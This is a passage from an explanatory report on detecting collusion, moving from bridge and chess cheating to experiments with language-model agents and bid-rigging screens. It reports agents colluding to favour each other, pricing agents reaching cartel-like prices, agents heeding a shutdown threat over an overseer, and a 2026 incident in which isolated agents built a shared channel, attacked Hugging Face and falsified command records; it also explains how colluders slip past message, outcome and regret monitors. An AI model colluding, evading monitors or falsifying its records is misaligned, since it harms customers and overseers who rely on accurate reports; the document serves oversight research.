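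Even a clear pattern of mutual help may have an innocent explanation. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes tournaments in which computer programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with each other. After one program narrowly beat another, a close look at the results revealed three entries that seemed to be helping particular rivals. But the help could have been triggered by ordinary moves that the favoured programs had good reason to make anyway, so the one-sided results could not show whether anyone had arranged them. The paper concludes that collusion with such simple triggers is "essentially undetectable".

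### How bridge officials weigh the evidence

Bridge officials have had to decide in real cases whether such patterns were enough to punish someone. In 2016 the European Bridge League banned two leading players, Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, for life from playing together and excluded each of them from its events for five years (Neapolitan Club, 2018). The league argued that they had signalled through the way they laid a card on the table.

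The players appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which overturned the decision in January 2018. According to the extract in the European Bridge League's *CAS Judgement released on Fantoni-Nunes appeal* (2018), most of the panel thought the league had failed to prove to their "comfortable satisfaction" that the pair had used the code to pass information. The panel added that this did not make the players innocent. Comfortable satisfaction is a standard of proof used in sport, higher than the balance of probabilities but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, according to Football Legal's *CAS 2018/A/5906 Kyle Cesare v. UEFA*.

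In that case, the league had to show that the players were using a particular code. Nicolas Hammond, a programmer and bridge player, has argued for a different approach. According to *Detecting Cheating at Bridge (2019)*, a review of his book on the subject, looking for the code is not enough against cheats who keep changing how they signal, but statistics can still identify them.

Officials soon had to rely much more on statistics, because the pandemic moved bridge online in 2020 and there were no gestures to film. Some players texted or phoned their partners, and others cheated alone by logging in under a second name as a spectator who could see all four hands, as The Spectator's *Bridge* (2020) describes. Both methods lead to bids and plays that are too good for the information a player should have, so a player's results can't reveal whether the partner was involved.

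Sarah Bell, who chaired the English Bridge Union's group investigating online cheating, explains its methods in a column for Bridge Base Online (BBO). One method was to measure how often a player chose the best opening lead, as calculated afterwards by a computer using all four hands. The opening lead is the first card played after the auction, when the player still cannot see anyone else's hand.

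For a baseline, an expert calculated this rate over tens of thousands of hands played by volunteers believed to be honest. The rate closely followed the players' rank in the union's grading system, so someone who did much better than the strongest players over many hands deserved a closer look. The group also knew that the rate depended on other things, such as the form of scoring and how aggressively a pair bid.

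Where it had enough data, the group also compared a player's results in events that allowed spectators with those in events that did not. This is close to an experiment, because a player's ability should be similar in both kinds of event, but someone who cheats by logging in as a spectator loses the advantage when spectators are barred. The comparison would not expose partners who talk by phone.

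Analysts then examined hundreds of hands per case to see whether a player took unusual actions only when the hidden cards favoured them. Often making risky bids on a short suit when the partner had strong support for it, but never when the partner did not, suggested cheating. Risky bids that failed about as often as expected counted in the player's favour. Several analysts judged the hands separately before comparing conclusions, because the judgements were partly subjective.

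Bell says no single piece of evidence was likely to prove anything, and that the group combined different kinds. The platform's records of who had been watching were especially useful. Neapolitan Club describes two cases in which such records were critical in identifying well-known players, and statistics and the hands themselves then helped bring about admissions.

How officials choose whom to investigate also affects what they find. According to a notice from the American Contract Bridge League (ACBL, 2020), the platform sent top scorers' results to a panel of experts after each session of an event. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it would miss bad players who cheat their way up to average, like the weak colluders in the poker experiment.

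The strength of statistical evidence also depends on how common cheating is. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, a set of slides by the University at Buffalo computer scientist Kenneth Regan, gives a rough calculation. Suppose an honest player would produce a result this suspicious once in 30,000 times. The odds that the player cheated are then about three to one if one player in 10,000 cheats, as Regan suggests may be true of games in person, and about 300 to one if one in 100 does, as may be true online. Regan regards odds between 100 and 1,000 to one as the range of comfortable satisfaction.

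The calculation favors the accuser because it assumes that a cheat would be certain to produce such a result. An official who tests many players also needs to account for the number tested. Among 3,000 honest players, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one has a result this suspicious. Other evidence, such as a login record, can make up for a low starting probability of cheating because it does not depend on the quality of play.

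### What agents' work would have to provide

The methods for bridge and poker depend on players having a limited set of actions. A bridge player has at most 38 possible calls in the auction and 13 cards to play. An AI agent working on a program can write almost anything, so two agents may never face the same choice twice, and nobody can list every reasonable action as Yan's test requires.

Everyone also agrees on what counts as winning a hand. Poker chips measure gains and losses exactly, and a computer can estimate what a position is worth partway through a hand. It is much harder to estimate how much one agent's comment on a software design improved another agent's prospects, and a collusion table can't be built without that estimate. Some experiments with teams of language models instead measure regret, the shortfall from the best available result.

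Games also repeat under the same rules, so small effects can add up over thousands of hands. In duplicate bridge, many tables play identical deals, so officials can see what other players did with exactly the same cards. This controls for difficulty without anyone having to define it. Finally, the record contains all the private information that the game itself gives the players. An overseer of AI agents would need logs of each agent's instructions, documents and tool results, and a rival company has no reason to hand over its agent's logs.

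Some agent tasks come close to these conditions. Repeated auctions have clear rules, numerical bids and measurable profits, and a company that runs its own code-review agents can keep complete logs. It can also build a baseline of honest behavior by rerunning fresh copies of its agents on the same cases, which bridge officials cannot do with human players.

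## Experiments with language-model agents

*Colosseum*, an audit by Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, uses tasks that resemble office work but can be scored exactly. In one task, agents represent software engineers dividing up tickets, which are small jobs listed in an issue tracker such as Jira. Each agent privately knows its engineer's skills and free hours. The agents exchange messages for several rounds, and then each claims one ticket or none. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the tickets claimed, and falls with the cost of the work and whenever two agents claim the same ticket. In a second task, agents run hospital departments and schedule patients, while a provisioner agent moves scarce supplies around. In a third, agents schedule meetings.

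### Regret inside a team

The team's score is a sum of credits to individual agents, so an auditor can calculate what any agent would have earned from a different choice without running the task again. Overall regret is the best possible total minus the total the team achieved. It measures how much the team lost, but not which agents lost it. For that, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's own regret, the extra credit it could have had by changing only its own choice:

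$$\delta_i(x) = \max_{a}\, r_i(a, x_{-i}) - r_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is all the agents' choices, $x_{-i}$ is the choices of every agent except $i$, and $r_i$ is agent $i$'s credit. Coalition regret is the average of $\delta_i over the colluders. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus coalition regret. It is positive when the colluders came closer, on average, than the others to the best result open to them.

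In this invented example, four agents share out tickets, and the best possible total is 32. In the second row, A and B collude by falsely telling C and D that the better tickets are gone.

| | Credits of A, B, C and D | Total | Overall regret | Regret of A and B | Regret of C and D | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 7, 6, 7, 6 | 26 | 6 | 1 each | 1 each | 0 |
| Colluding run | 9, 8, 5, 4 | 26 | 6 | 0 each | 3 each | 3 |

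A and B gained exactly what C and D lost, so a manager who sees only the total will miss the shift, though it shows up in the coalition advantage.

Coalition advantage can also miss collusion, because an agent's regret counts only the options that the others' actions leave open to it. If A and B claim the two best tickets first, C and D may have nothing better left to choose. Their regret is then zero, and so is the coalition advantage, even though A and B gained by leaving C and D worse off.

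### What a private channel changed

The main experiment is the controlled comparison described earlier, in which two randomly chosen agents either did or did not get a private channel. A third version also told the pair to maximise their joint reward. Nakamura and colleagues calculated coalition advantage and had another language model, GPT-5.4, score the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Condition | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose collusion score rose by at least one point |
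|---|---|---|
| Private channel, no instruction to collude | 11 of 19 (57.89%) | 2 of 19 (10.53%) |
| Private channel and an instruction to maximise joint reward | 15 of 19 (78.95%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |

Chance could explain the apparent evidence in the first row of widespread collusion that the judge could not see. If the channel had no effect, random variation alone would raise the advantage in about half the models, and 11 or more of the 19 would show a rise about a third of the time. Under the same assumption of no effect, 15 or more would show a rise only about 1% of the time, so the effect of the instruction is much harder to explain by chance.

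The paper's significance tests also show that, without instructions, the private channel had a reliable effect on what the agents wrote but not on what they did. It raised coalition advantage by an average of 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19, one-sided p = 0.25) and the judge's score by 0.51 points (interval 0.35 to 0.71, p = 0.000017). One model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed a significant rise in coalition advantage when the researchers ran it on 50 random seeds rather than ten. They had picked it because it looked promising in the first round, and they describe the result as exploratory.

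Even the change in the messages is hard to interpret. In one example from a private channel, an agent tells its partner it is claiming a poster-copying job that suits its skills, and suggests that the partner take something else to avoid duplication. A good colleague would write the same message. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues say they cannot fully separate this effect from that of secrecy. An overseer who treated every rise in the judge's score as collusion would probably accuse many agents that were only coordinating their work.

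### Failed plans and quiet gains

Some agents planned to collude but then did not, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". It was clearest in teams of Kimi-K2-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The colluders in these teams agreed on plans in the ticket task but gained little from them. Other agents might already have taken the good tickets, so Nakamura and colleagues let the colluders choose first. The colluders' results hardly improved, although better choices were available.

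A message monitor would flag these agents and an outcome monitor would clear them, because they tried to collude but failed. The attempt matters to anyone deciding whether to trust them with more important work. The failure may only reflect a lack of skill, and a more capable model might carry out the same plan. Encouraging agents to be ruthless did not help them much. In the ticket task, a plain instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward raised coalition advantage more than instructions that urged deception and manipulation.

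The opposite happened in the hospital task, where some colluders gained while the team's total reward stayed normal. The researchers told some coalitions to maximise their own reward while leaving the total unchanged. This usually worked when the coalition included the provisioner, which controls the supplies that every department needs. Overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for honest teams. The coalition's own regret was 0.02 to 0.08, and its advantage was usually positive. Coalitions of departments alone also kept the total near normal, but their own regret was 0.2 to 0.32 because they had few ways to shift resources towards themselves.

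An overseer who tracked only the hospital's total output would therefore have missed the successful coalitions. The bound on hidden harm does not protect against this, because a transfer from some departments to others does not show up in the total. Recording each department's result would expose the transfer. The experiment also suggests looking first at agents that control supplies, since one agent's control over supplies mattered more than how cunning its partners were.

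Coalition advantage worked as a measure because the researchers knew who was in the coalition, but an overseer usually doesn't know this. A team of six contains 15 possible pairs. If the overseer tests each pair with a 5% false positive rate, and the tests are roughly independent, the overseer will falsely accuse at least one pair in an honest team about half the time. Larger teams and larger coalitions make false accusations more likely.

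The tasks are also single-step, so agents cannot take turns, build trust or return favours later, and harm cannot accumulate. Most teams consisted of copies of one model. *Colosseum* is best read as a test of whether agents will take a single opportunity to favour each other. Markets are a better setting for studying repeated interactions.

### High prices without messages

In Lee's simulated markets, described earlier, agents reached high prices with no channel except the prices themselves. An earlier experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), made this widely known. Two GPT-4 agents each set the price of one product for 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Each also wrote notes that it could read in the next period. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit,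 and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer program.

The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One version repeated that profit was the goal, and the other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, meaning the prices at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price for a single period. Under the first version, total profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. Neither version asked for collusion, but a few harmless-looking words made a large difference to customers.

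To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes for mentions of price wars. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned one, but nearly all of those expressed a wish to avoid it. When the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence of this kind, the agent set substantially higher prices than before. They also found that an agent tended to lower its price after its competitor did, as it would if it were punishing undercutting. In an August 2026 revision, they report that the main results hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

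Colluding without messages worked less well in a busier market. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five sellers and five buyers, all language models, trade metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller \$80 and was worth \$100 to a buyer, so the researchers took \$90 as the competitive price. In most conditions, the sellers could message one another.

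| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | \$87.71 | \$613 |
| Messages | \$90.52 | \$451 |
| Messages, with an overseer reading them | \$86.24 | \$365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | \$96.26 | \$378 |
| Messages, with both | \$96.16 | \$450 |

After the first ten rounds, the sellers' asking prices stayed above \$90 only when the sellers could exchange messages. Their prices also grew more alike in that case. Having five sellers rather than two and having buyers who could bargain may each explain part of the difference from the GPT-4 experiment.

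The sellers who talked earned less in total, presumably because they held out for high prices and sold fewer lots, though the profit figures are uncertain enough that the difference could be chance. An overseer who watched asking prices would have had reason to suspect these sellers. One who defined collusion by extra profit would not, even though buyers can lose from an attempted cartel when the sellers don't gain.

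The overseer in this experiment was another language model, which scored the sellers' messages for collusion. The sellers knew about the overseer and had been warned that they could lose their licences, and prices fell. But when a message from the chief executive threatened to shut down agents that did not keep their margins up, the agents gave that threat more weight, and the overseer had almost no effect on the price.

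### Forcing one agent to cheat

High prices alone don't explain why customers are paying too much. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) start from the economist's view that a cartel holds together only if its members punish anyone who undercuts the others. Sellers may instead keep prices high because they misjudge the market, follow a crude rule or wrongly expect to be punished for a price cut. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to know how a seller would have responded if a rival had cut its price.

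Their test creates the price cut in a copy of the market:

- The auditor saves the state of a running market and makes a copy, including each agent's history, its notes and the random numbers that will shape its future answers.
- In the copy, the auditor forces one agent to cut its price for one period.
- Both markets continue, and the auditor compares them.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the auditor forces one of them to charge 1.63, a cut of 10%. If the other firm charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full, which counts as a response of 1. A firm that cared only about its current profit would also respond, by between 0.29 and 0.44 depending on the prices, so the auditor looks for a response above that level. The auditor also checks whether the forced cut left the cheating firm worse off over the next several periods, since a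 punishment doesn't deter cheating if cheating remains profitable.

Tran and Yu used the test on small models they had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn more. One agent learned against a rival that always copied its last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. They then paired each agent with a copy of itself. The table shows one training run of each kind, with profits measured against those of competitive firms.

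| Training rival | Profit, as a multiple of competitive profit | Response to a 10% cut | Cheater's gain, in periods of competitive profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the agent's last price | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Often undercuts the agent | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned almost the same profits, so no test on prices or profits could have distinguished them. But in the first pair, neither firm would have reacted to a price cut, so either could have profited by making one. Each had learned to avoid cutting prices because its rival in training always responded with a cut of its own. That rival never cut first, so the agent never learned to respond to a cut. Each agent in the second pair had learned to copy its rival's cuts, so the two punish each other for cutting prices without having been taught to.

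The enforcement was weak. Only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced a pair that enforced high prices, and in re-runs of the experiment, price cuts of 5% or less were still profitable. The language models hardly ever tried a full price war, so none of them discovered this way to deter the rival.

Of nine pricing agents that worked from instructions alone, without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Many of the others seemed to follow crude rules about numbers. In six of the seven model setups tested this way, expressing all prices in a currency unit ten times smaller changed where the seller set its price between the competitive and monopoly levels, although the unit should make no difference.

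These results weaken part of the evidence from the GPT-4 experiment. A version of the open model gpt-oss-20b that considered only the current period also lowered its price after its competitor did, although an agent that ignores the future has no reason to punish anyone. Matching a competitor's price cut is therefore poor evidence of enforcement. Agents' notes are also poor evidence, because several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated when the test gave it a reason to. However, Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, and the experiment with replaced plans still suggests that worry about price wars kept GPT-4's prices up.

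The two pairs in the table are equally bad for customers, but the difference between them affects the choice of remedy. A new seller that cut its prices would win business from the first pair, which would not react, while the second pair would lower its prices too.

The deviation test can also miss collusion. If two agents once agreed to add 10% to every bid, and the auditor forces one of them to bid low, the other may keep adding 10%, so the test detects no punishment. Copies of one model may be especially likely to keep such an agreement without the threat of punishment. The test would also miss agents that ignore a single low bid and punish only repeated ones.

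Its most demanding requirement is a copy of the market and everyone in it. An auditor with less access might still be able to query each seller's pricing program. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes using a map that shows which prices the programs would set next after each combination of prices. In a reward-and-punishment scheme, many routes through the map should lead back to the same high prices. The paper found that, for simple learning algorithms, two such features correlated strongly with a standard profit-based index of collusion. The method requires that the programs not change while the auditor queries them. The map would also have to be far larger for a language-model agent that responds to a hundred past periods and its own notes.

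### Auditing prices for regret

Another approach needs only one seller's records. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing whether the seller could have made noticeably more money by pricing differently. A competitive seller already earns about as much as it can, given what others charge, while a cartel member deliberately passes up the profit it could make by undercutting the others.

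Their measure is calibrated regret, which other authors call swap regret. The auditor takes all the rounds in which the seller charged a particular price, and asks whether some other price would have earned more in those same rounds. Adding up the missed profit for every price the seller used, and averaging over all $T$ rounds, gives

$$R = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\bigr], \qquad u_t(p) = (p-c)\,x_t(p)$$

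where $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $c$ is the seller's cost per unit and $x_t(p)$ is how much it would have sold at price $p$. The rule $\sigma$ replaces each price with another, and the maximum picks the best such rule. If every seller's regret shrinks towards zero over time, their joint behaviour approaches an equilibrium of the one-period pricing game. All the sellers in a market therefore cannot pass an accurate audit while keeping prices above every competitive equilibrium.

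A simpler measure compares the seller's results only with those of the best single price it could have charged throughout. Hartline and colleagues show how colluders could evade this measure. In their example, each buyer's values for two products are drawn at random between 0 and 1. The sellers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2, and the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, to match Seller 2.

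Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer this way, slightly more than the 0.177 it would get from the best single price, so the simpler measure detects no problem. Calibrated regret treats the rounds with a price of 0.66 separately. These rounds contribute about 0.158 to the average profit per buyer, but a price of 0.60 in the same rounds would have contributed 0.171. The audit would flag Seller 1 for forgoing this extra profit.

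This audit mostly avoids mistaking honest agents that act alike for colluders. Hotels in a business district all raise their prices midweek, and an auditor testing for correlation would need to know why. The regret audit checks only whether each hotel's midweek price was a good one for that hotel. It doesn't penalize sellers for shared information, training or blind spots as long as their prices are close to the most profitable ones available.

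A failed audit does not prove collusion. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that a seller can fail because its algorithm is bad or because it has learned a collusive strategy such as tit-for-tat, in which a seller copies its rival's last move. An untrained agent that keeps charging more than the monopoly price would also fail. So would both of the high-priced pairs in the deviation test, since each firm could have earned more in any one period by undercutting the other. A regulator might reasonably require all of them to change, even without proof that any had coordinated.

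Passing is even weaker evidence about coordination. The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost, so the seller passes if its prices make sense for any plausible cost. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, demonstrate the problem with two sellers that use Q-learning, an older learning algorithm known to reach high prices. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller fails if the auditor knows its cost but passes if the auditor considers 0.3 plausible, even though nobody programmed it to disguise its cost.

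Sellers could also pass the test by ignoring information that would have led them to lower prices. Hartline and colleagues accept both loopholes, arguing that regulators already face them with human sellers. American courts generally require evidence of an express agreement and do not treat high prices alone as illegal, so a test that a seller can fail based on its pricing records alone would be stricter than current law.

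Colluders that coordinate when to bid high and when to bid low may not need either loophole. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) considers a coalition in which each member's prices, taken alone, have the same distribution as an honest seller's. The coalition differs only in how its members' prices move together, as with the two colluding code reviewers. Any test that compares one agent's price distribution with a competitive benchmark therefore flags the coalition no more often than it flags honest agents.

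The paper argues that the regret audit also fails. Honest agents in a real market make mistakes, so an auditor has to tolerate some regret, and the coordination does not push regret above that level. Using records from a real market, the paper estimates that a coalition of five could take 4.6% or 10.6% of sellers' revenue, depending on the assumed background noise. To find such a coalition, an overseer would have to compare the agents' records with one another, which again requires an honest baseline.

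The audit also requires a lot of data. The auditor must estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge, and can do so only if the seller varies its prices at random and records the probability of each price. The 2025 version of the audit allows a seller to avoid some prices, but the auditor must then assume the sales at those prices that would count most against the seller. If a seller always charges the same price, the auditor must assume that a lower price would have sold to everyone and a higher one would have lost no customers, so even an honest seller would normally fail.

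The theorem in the 2025 paper guarantees a correct verdict only after about 7 billion rounds if there are ten possible prices up to 1, the seller uses each with a probability of at least 5%, and the auditor wants 95% confidence at a regret threshold of 0.01. That figure is a cautious upper limit, and the Q-learning example used a million rounds. But GPT-4's market ran for just 300, and a language-model agent that sets one price a day would take nearly 3,000 years to reach a million. The method suits large online markets much better than occasional contracts between firms.

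### Records from a real incident

In a real incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing, and had meant to isolate from one another, set up a shared message board, and many of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how they had worked together, and could read their messages and reasoning instead of inferring coordination from prices or regret. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied mainly on a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. Both sets of records were incomplete because the agents had also communicated in other places. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had also falsified small parts of the record so that it showed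 a different command from the one they had run.

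## Cartels caught and missed through their bids

Competition authorities usually have far less evidence than METR had. Firms in a bid-rigging cartel secretly agree which of them will win a contract, and the others submit cover bids, which are deliberately too high to win. Unless a member confesses, the authority may see only the bids. Economists have spent decades looking for collusion in bids alone, and their results are the longest record of how well an overseer can detect collusion without the colluders' messages.

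### Bids that costs should explain

Honest road builders' bids rise and fall together because a long road costs every firm more to build than a short one. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, allow for this by predicting each bid from cost factors all the firms can observe, such as each firm's distance from the site and current workload. They then test the part of each bid the prediction doesn't explain.

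If two firms are competing, the unexplained parts of their bids should be independent. In this invented example, firms A and B bid in four tenders (contracts put out to bid). The table shows how far each bid was above or below its predicted value, as a percentage.

| Tender | A, honest | B, honest | A, colluding | B, colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4% | +3% | −4% | +6% |
| 2 | −4% | +3% | +6% | −4% |
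| 3 | +4% | −3% | −4% | +6% |
| 4 | −4% | −3% | +6% | −4% |

The honest firms' deviations have a correlation of zero. The colluding firms take turns winning, so one bids low when the other bids high, and the correlation is −1. If both padded their bids to protect a third firm, the correlation would be positive.

Bajari and Ye also test for exchangeability, which means that a firm's bid depends on its rivals' costs but not on who the rivals are. Suppose A bids 500,000 francs when the rival nearest the site is C, but 540,000 when it is B, even though each is ten kilometres away and has the same workload. If A is bidding honestly, it has no reason to bid higher against B than against C. The test estimates how strongly each firm's bids respond to distance, workload and the position of its rivals, and checks whether two firms respond in the same way.

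Bajari and Ye tried both tests on 138 auctions for sealing road surfaces in Minnesota and the Dakotas. Of the 23 pairs of firms that had bid in the same auction at least four times, four failed the independence test and another failed the exchangeability test. Only two of these five pairs had competed often. The market's largest firm was in both pairs, and its owner had received a prison sentence for bid-rigging in the 1980s. But collusion by either pair would have implied profit margins much higher than two experienced contractors thought plausible, so Bajari and Ye judged competition far more likely.

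A pair can also fail because the analysis leaves out a cost. Many pairs failed in an early version of this analysis. When Bajari and Ye described the pattern to contractors, the contractors immediately pointed out that firms familiar with a state's regulations had an advantage there, and the final version accounted for it.

The regression can also create a correlation. It gives every auction its own average, so the unexplained parts of the bids in one auction must add up to zero. With three independent and equally variable bidders, that alone produces a correlation of −0.5 between any two of them. Three was the most common number of bids in this market. The pair with the strongest statistical evidence against it had a correlation of −0.52, so much of that evidence may come from the regression.

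Bajari and Ye concede that a cartel could pass both tests. If every firm in the market works out its honest bid and multiplies it by 1.1, the bids still relate to costs and to one another as honest bids would, but customers pay 10% more. In 2003 they knew of no real cartel that had passed. Known cartels had been much less careful. For example, Wachs and Kertész (2019), in *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets*, describe dairies in 1980s Ohio that often bid less to supply milk to schools further away, although transport was a major cost.

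### Bids that lie too close together

Authorities rarely know firms' costs, and asking for them would alert a cartel. The variance screen uses only the bids. It flags a tender as suspicious when the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean, is low. A related screen for cover bids divides the gap between the two lowest bids by the standard deviation of the losing bids. The result is called the relative distance, and a value well above 1 means that the winning bid is far from a tight group of losing bids.

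| | Competitive tender | Rigged tender |
|---|---|---|
| Bids, in thousands of francs | 400, 412, 440, 470, 508 | 500, 520, 526, 534, 540 |
| Mean | 446 | 524 |
| Standard deviation | 44 | 15 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Gap between the two lowest bids | 12 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of losing bids | 41 | 8.8 |
| Relative distance | 0.29 | 2.3 |

These bids are invented, but they follow a pattern that *Screening for Bid-rigging* (Imhof, Karagök and Rutz, 2017) describes from Swiss cases. Witnesses said that cartels usually kept the chosen winner's bid 3–5% below the next one, so that the buyer would not prefer another firm for its quality. The losing bids were close together because no firm wanted to look expensive. The pattern is not universal. Prices varied less during a cartel in lysine, an animal-feed additive, but earlier research could not confirm the same for a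 citric acid cartel.

Imhof, Karagök and Rutz used both screens to find a cartel that nobody had reported. The Swiss Competition Commission wanted to depend less on whistleblowers, so they examined 282 road contracts that one canton had awarded between 2004 and 2010. In all, 138 firms had bid. Neither screen showed anything unusual over time in the canton as a whole, so they searched for a smaller group in four steps:

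- They picked out contracts with a coefficient of variation of at most 0.06 and a relative distance above 1, which left 80. The limit of 0.06 came from cartels that the commission already knew about.
- They listed the 17 firms that had bid on at least a tenth of those contracts, and found a group of six that kept meeting one another.
- They mapped the group's bids and found that most of its joint activity was in one region. The group had won 19 of the 21 suspicious contracts there.
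- They compared the six firms' bids in pairs. When one firm won, the others were rarely close, and the wins were spread fairly evenly.

The commission opened an investigation in 2013, found proof of collusion when it searched the firms, and sanctioned eight firms in the See-Gaster region in 2016.

The same thresholds perform poorly on single tenders. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) tested them on tenders from two Swiss cartels, in See-Gaster and Graubünden, where the rigged tenders were already known. When honest outsiders had also bid, the thresholds were right about half the time, no better than chance, and caught only 8–14% of the rigged tenders. The original search succeeded because its weak signals repeatedly involved the same few firms in the same place.

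### How accurate the screens are

More recent screens use machine learning. Researchers train an algorithm on several statistics about each tender and a label for whether the tender was rigged, so that it learns which combinations of statistics indicate collusion. They then test it on tenders that were not in the training data.

Honest outsiders' bids can hide a cartel's tight cluster. If an outsider bids 600,000 francs in the rigged tender above, the coefficient of variation rises from 0.029 to 0.063, just above the See-Gaster limit. Wallimann and colleagues also addressed this problem, by calculating the screens for every possible group of three or four bids. Six bids contain 20 groups of three and 15 groups of four, and some of these contain only cartel bids.

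The widest test, *Public procurement cartels* (Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues, 2025), combined many indicators, including the number of bidders and the use of subcontractors, across 73 cartels in seven European countries.

| Study | Tenders | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Wallimann and colleagues | Swiss cartels, all bidders colluding | 81–83% |
| Wallimann and colleagues | Swiss cartels with outsiders, ordinary screens | 61–77% |
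| Wallimann and colleagues | Swiss cartels with outsiders, screens on groups of bids | 67–84% |
| Fazekas and colleagues | A single cartel | 94–97% |
| Fazekas and colleagues | 73 cartels in seven countries | 70–84% |

Accuracy is lower across many cartels because they rig bids in different ways. Some submit extra bids to make a tender look competitive, while others tell members not to bid, so an indicator that works for one cartel can miss another.

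Screens are also hard to move to a new market. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* reports that rigging changed the distribution of bids in a similar way in 12 of 13 markets. But the normal level of each statistic and the size of the change varied, even within one country, so a threshold from one market may be wrong in another. *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging* (2021) reports that when models were trained on Swiss tenders and tested on Japanese ones, or the reverse, they became much better at recognising one class of tender than the other, apparently because some rigged Japanese tenders looked like honest Swiss ones.

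A screen's error rate is hard to measure in a market where nobody knows which tenders were rigged. Wallimann and Sticher (2023), in *On suspicious tracks*, trained screens on three Swiss cartels, reached 80% accuracy and then applied them to 1,818 tenders by the Swiss Federal Railways. Depending on the method and threshold, the screens flagged between 2.6% and 10.9% of the tenders, which is fewer than 200. If they had wrongly flagged 20% of honest tenders, they would have flagged about 360 even in a market with no cartel. The error rates had evidently changed, and there were no confirmed cases from which to estimate the new ones.

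As with cheating at chess, many accusations will be wrong if collusion is rare. If 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged, a screen that correctly classifies 80% of the rigged tenders and 80% of the honest ones will flag 40 rigged tenders and 190 honest ones. An authority needs the later steps of the See-Gaster search, or something like them, before it can act.

### The Ticino cartel

Bajari and Ye wrote that they knew of no cartel that had passed their tests. At the time, road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino were running one that came close to passing. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) reconstructs how it worked from a written agreement of thirteen articles, which the firms called the convention. The paper compares 183 rigged tenders, from January 1999 to March 2005, with 40 from the year after the cartel ended.

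All 17 firms in the records had to attend weekly meetings, where they shared out every public contract and every private one above 20,000 francs. Each firm calculated its own full bid for a tender, and the meeting then set the winning price. The convention required members to base cover bids on "justifiable cost calculations for each individual item" and to avoid identical amounts. A losing firm could therefore have given a credible explanation of its price if an official had asked.

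Members had good reason to obey, because a firm that broke the agreement risked losing its asphalt and, with it, its business. Asphalt has to reach the site before it cools, so road builders need a mixing plant within about 50–80 kilometres. Cartel members controlled between 60% and 80% of the local supply, and the convention banned sales to outsiders.

The convention gave contracts mainly to firms with little other work or with premises near the site, and these firms would often have won an honest auction too. To check whether the cartel followed this rule, Imhof, Madies and Huber tried to predict which of the two lowest bidders in each tender had won. Predictions based on distance and workload were right about 70% of the time. Predictions based on whose turn it was, using measures such as the time since a firm's last win, were right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.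 The losing bids also followed costs, with more distant firms tending to bid higher.

Giving each job to the firm with the lowest cost increased the cartel's profit and required no payments between members. It also reproduced the relation between costs and bids that the Bajari and Ye tests check for. The next table shows how many pairs of firms failed each test, before and after correcting for the number of pairs tested.

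| Test | Failed during the cartel | After correction | Failed after the cartel | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 17 of 103 | 2 | 4 of 47 | 1 |
| Exchangeability | 34 of 103 | 18 | 14 of 26 | 10 |

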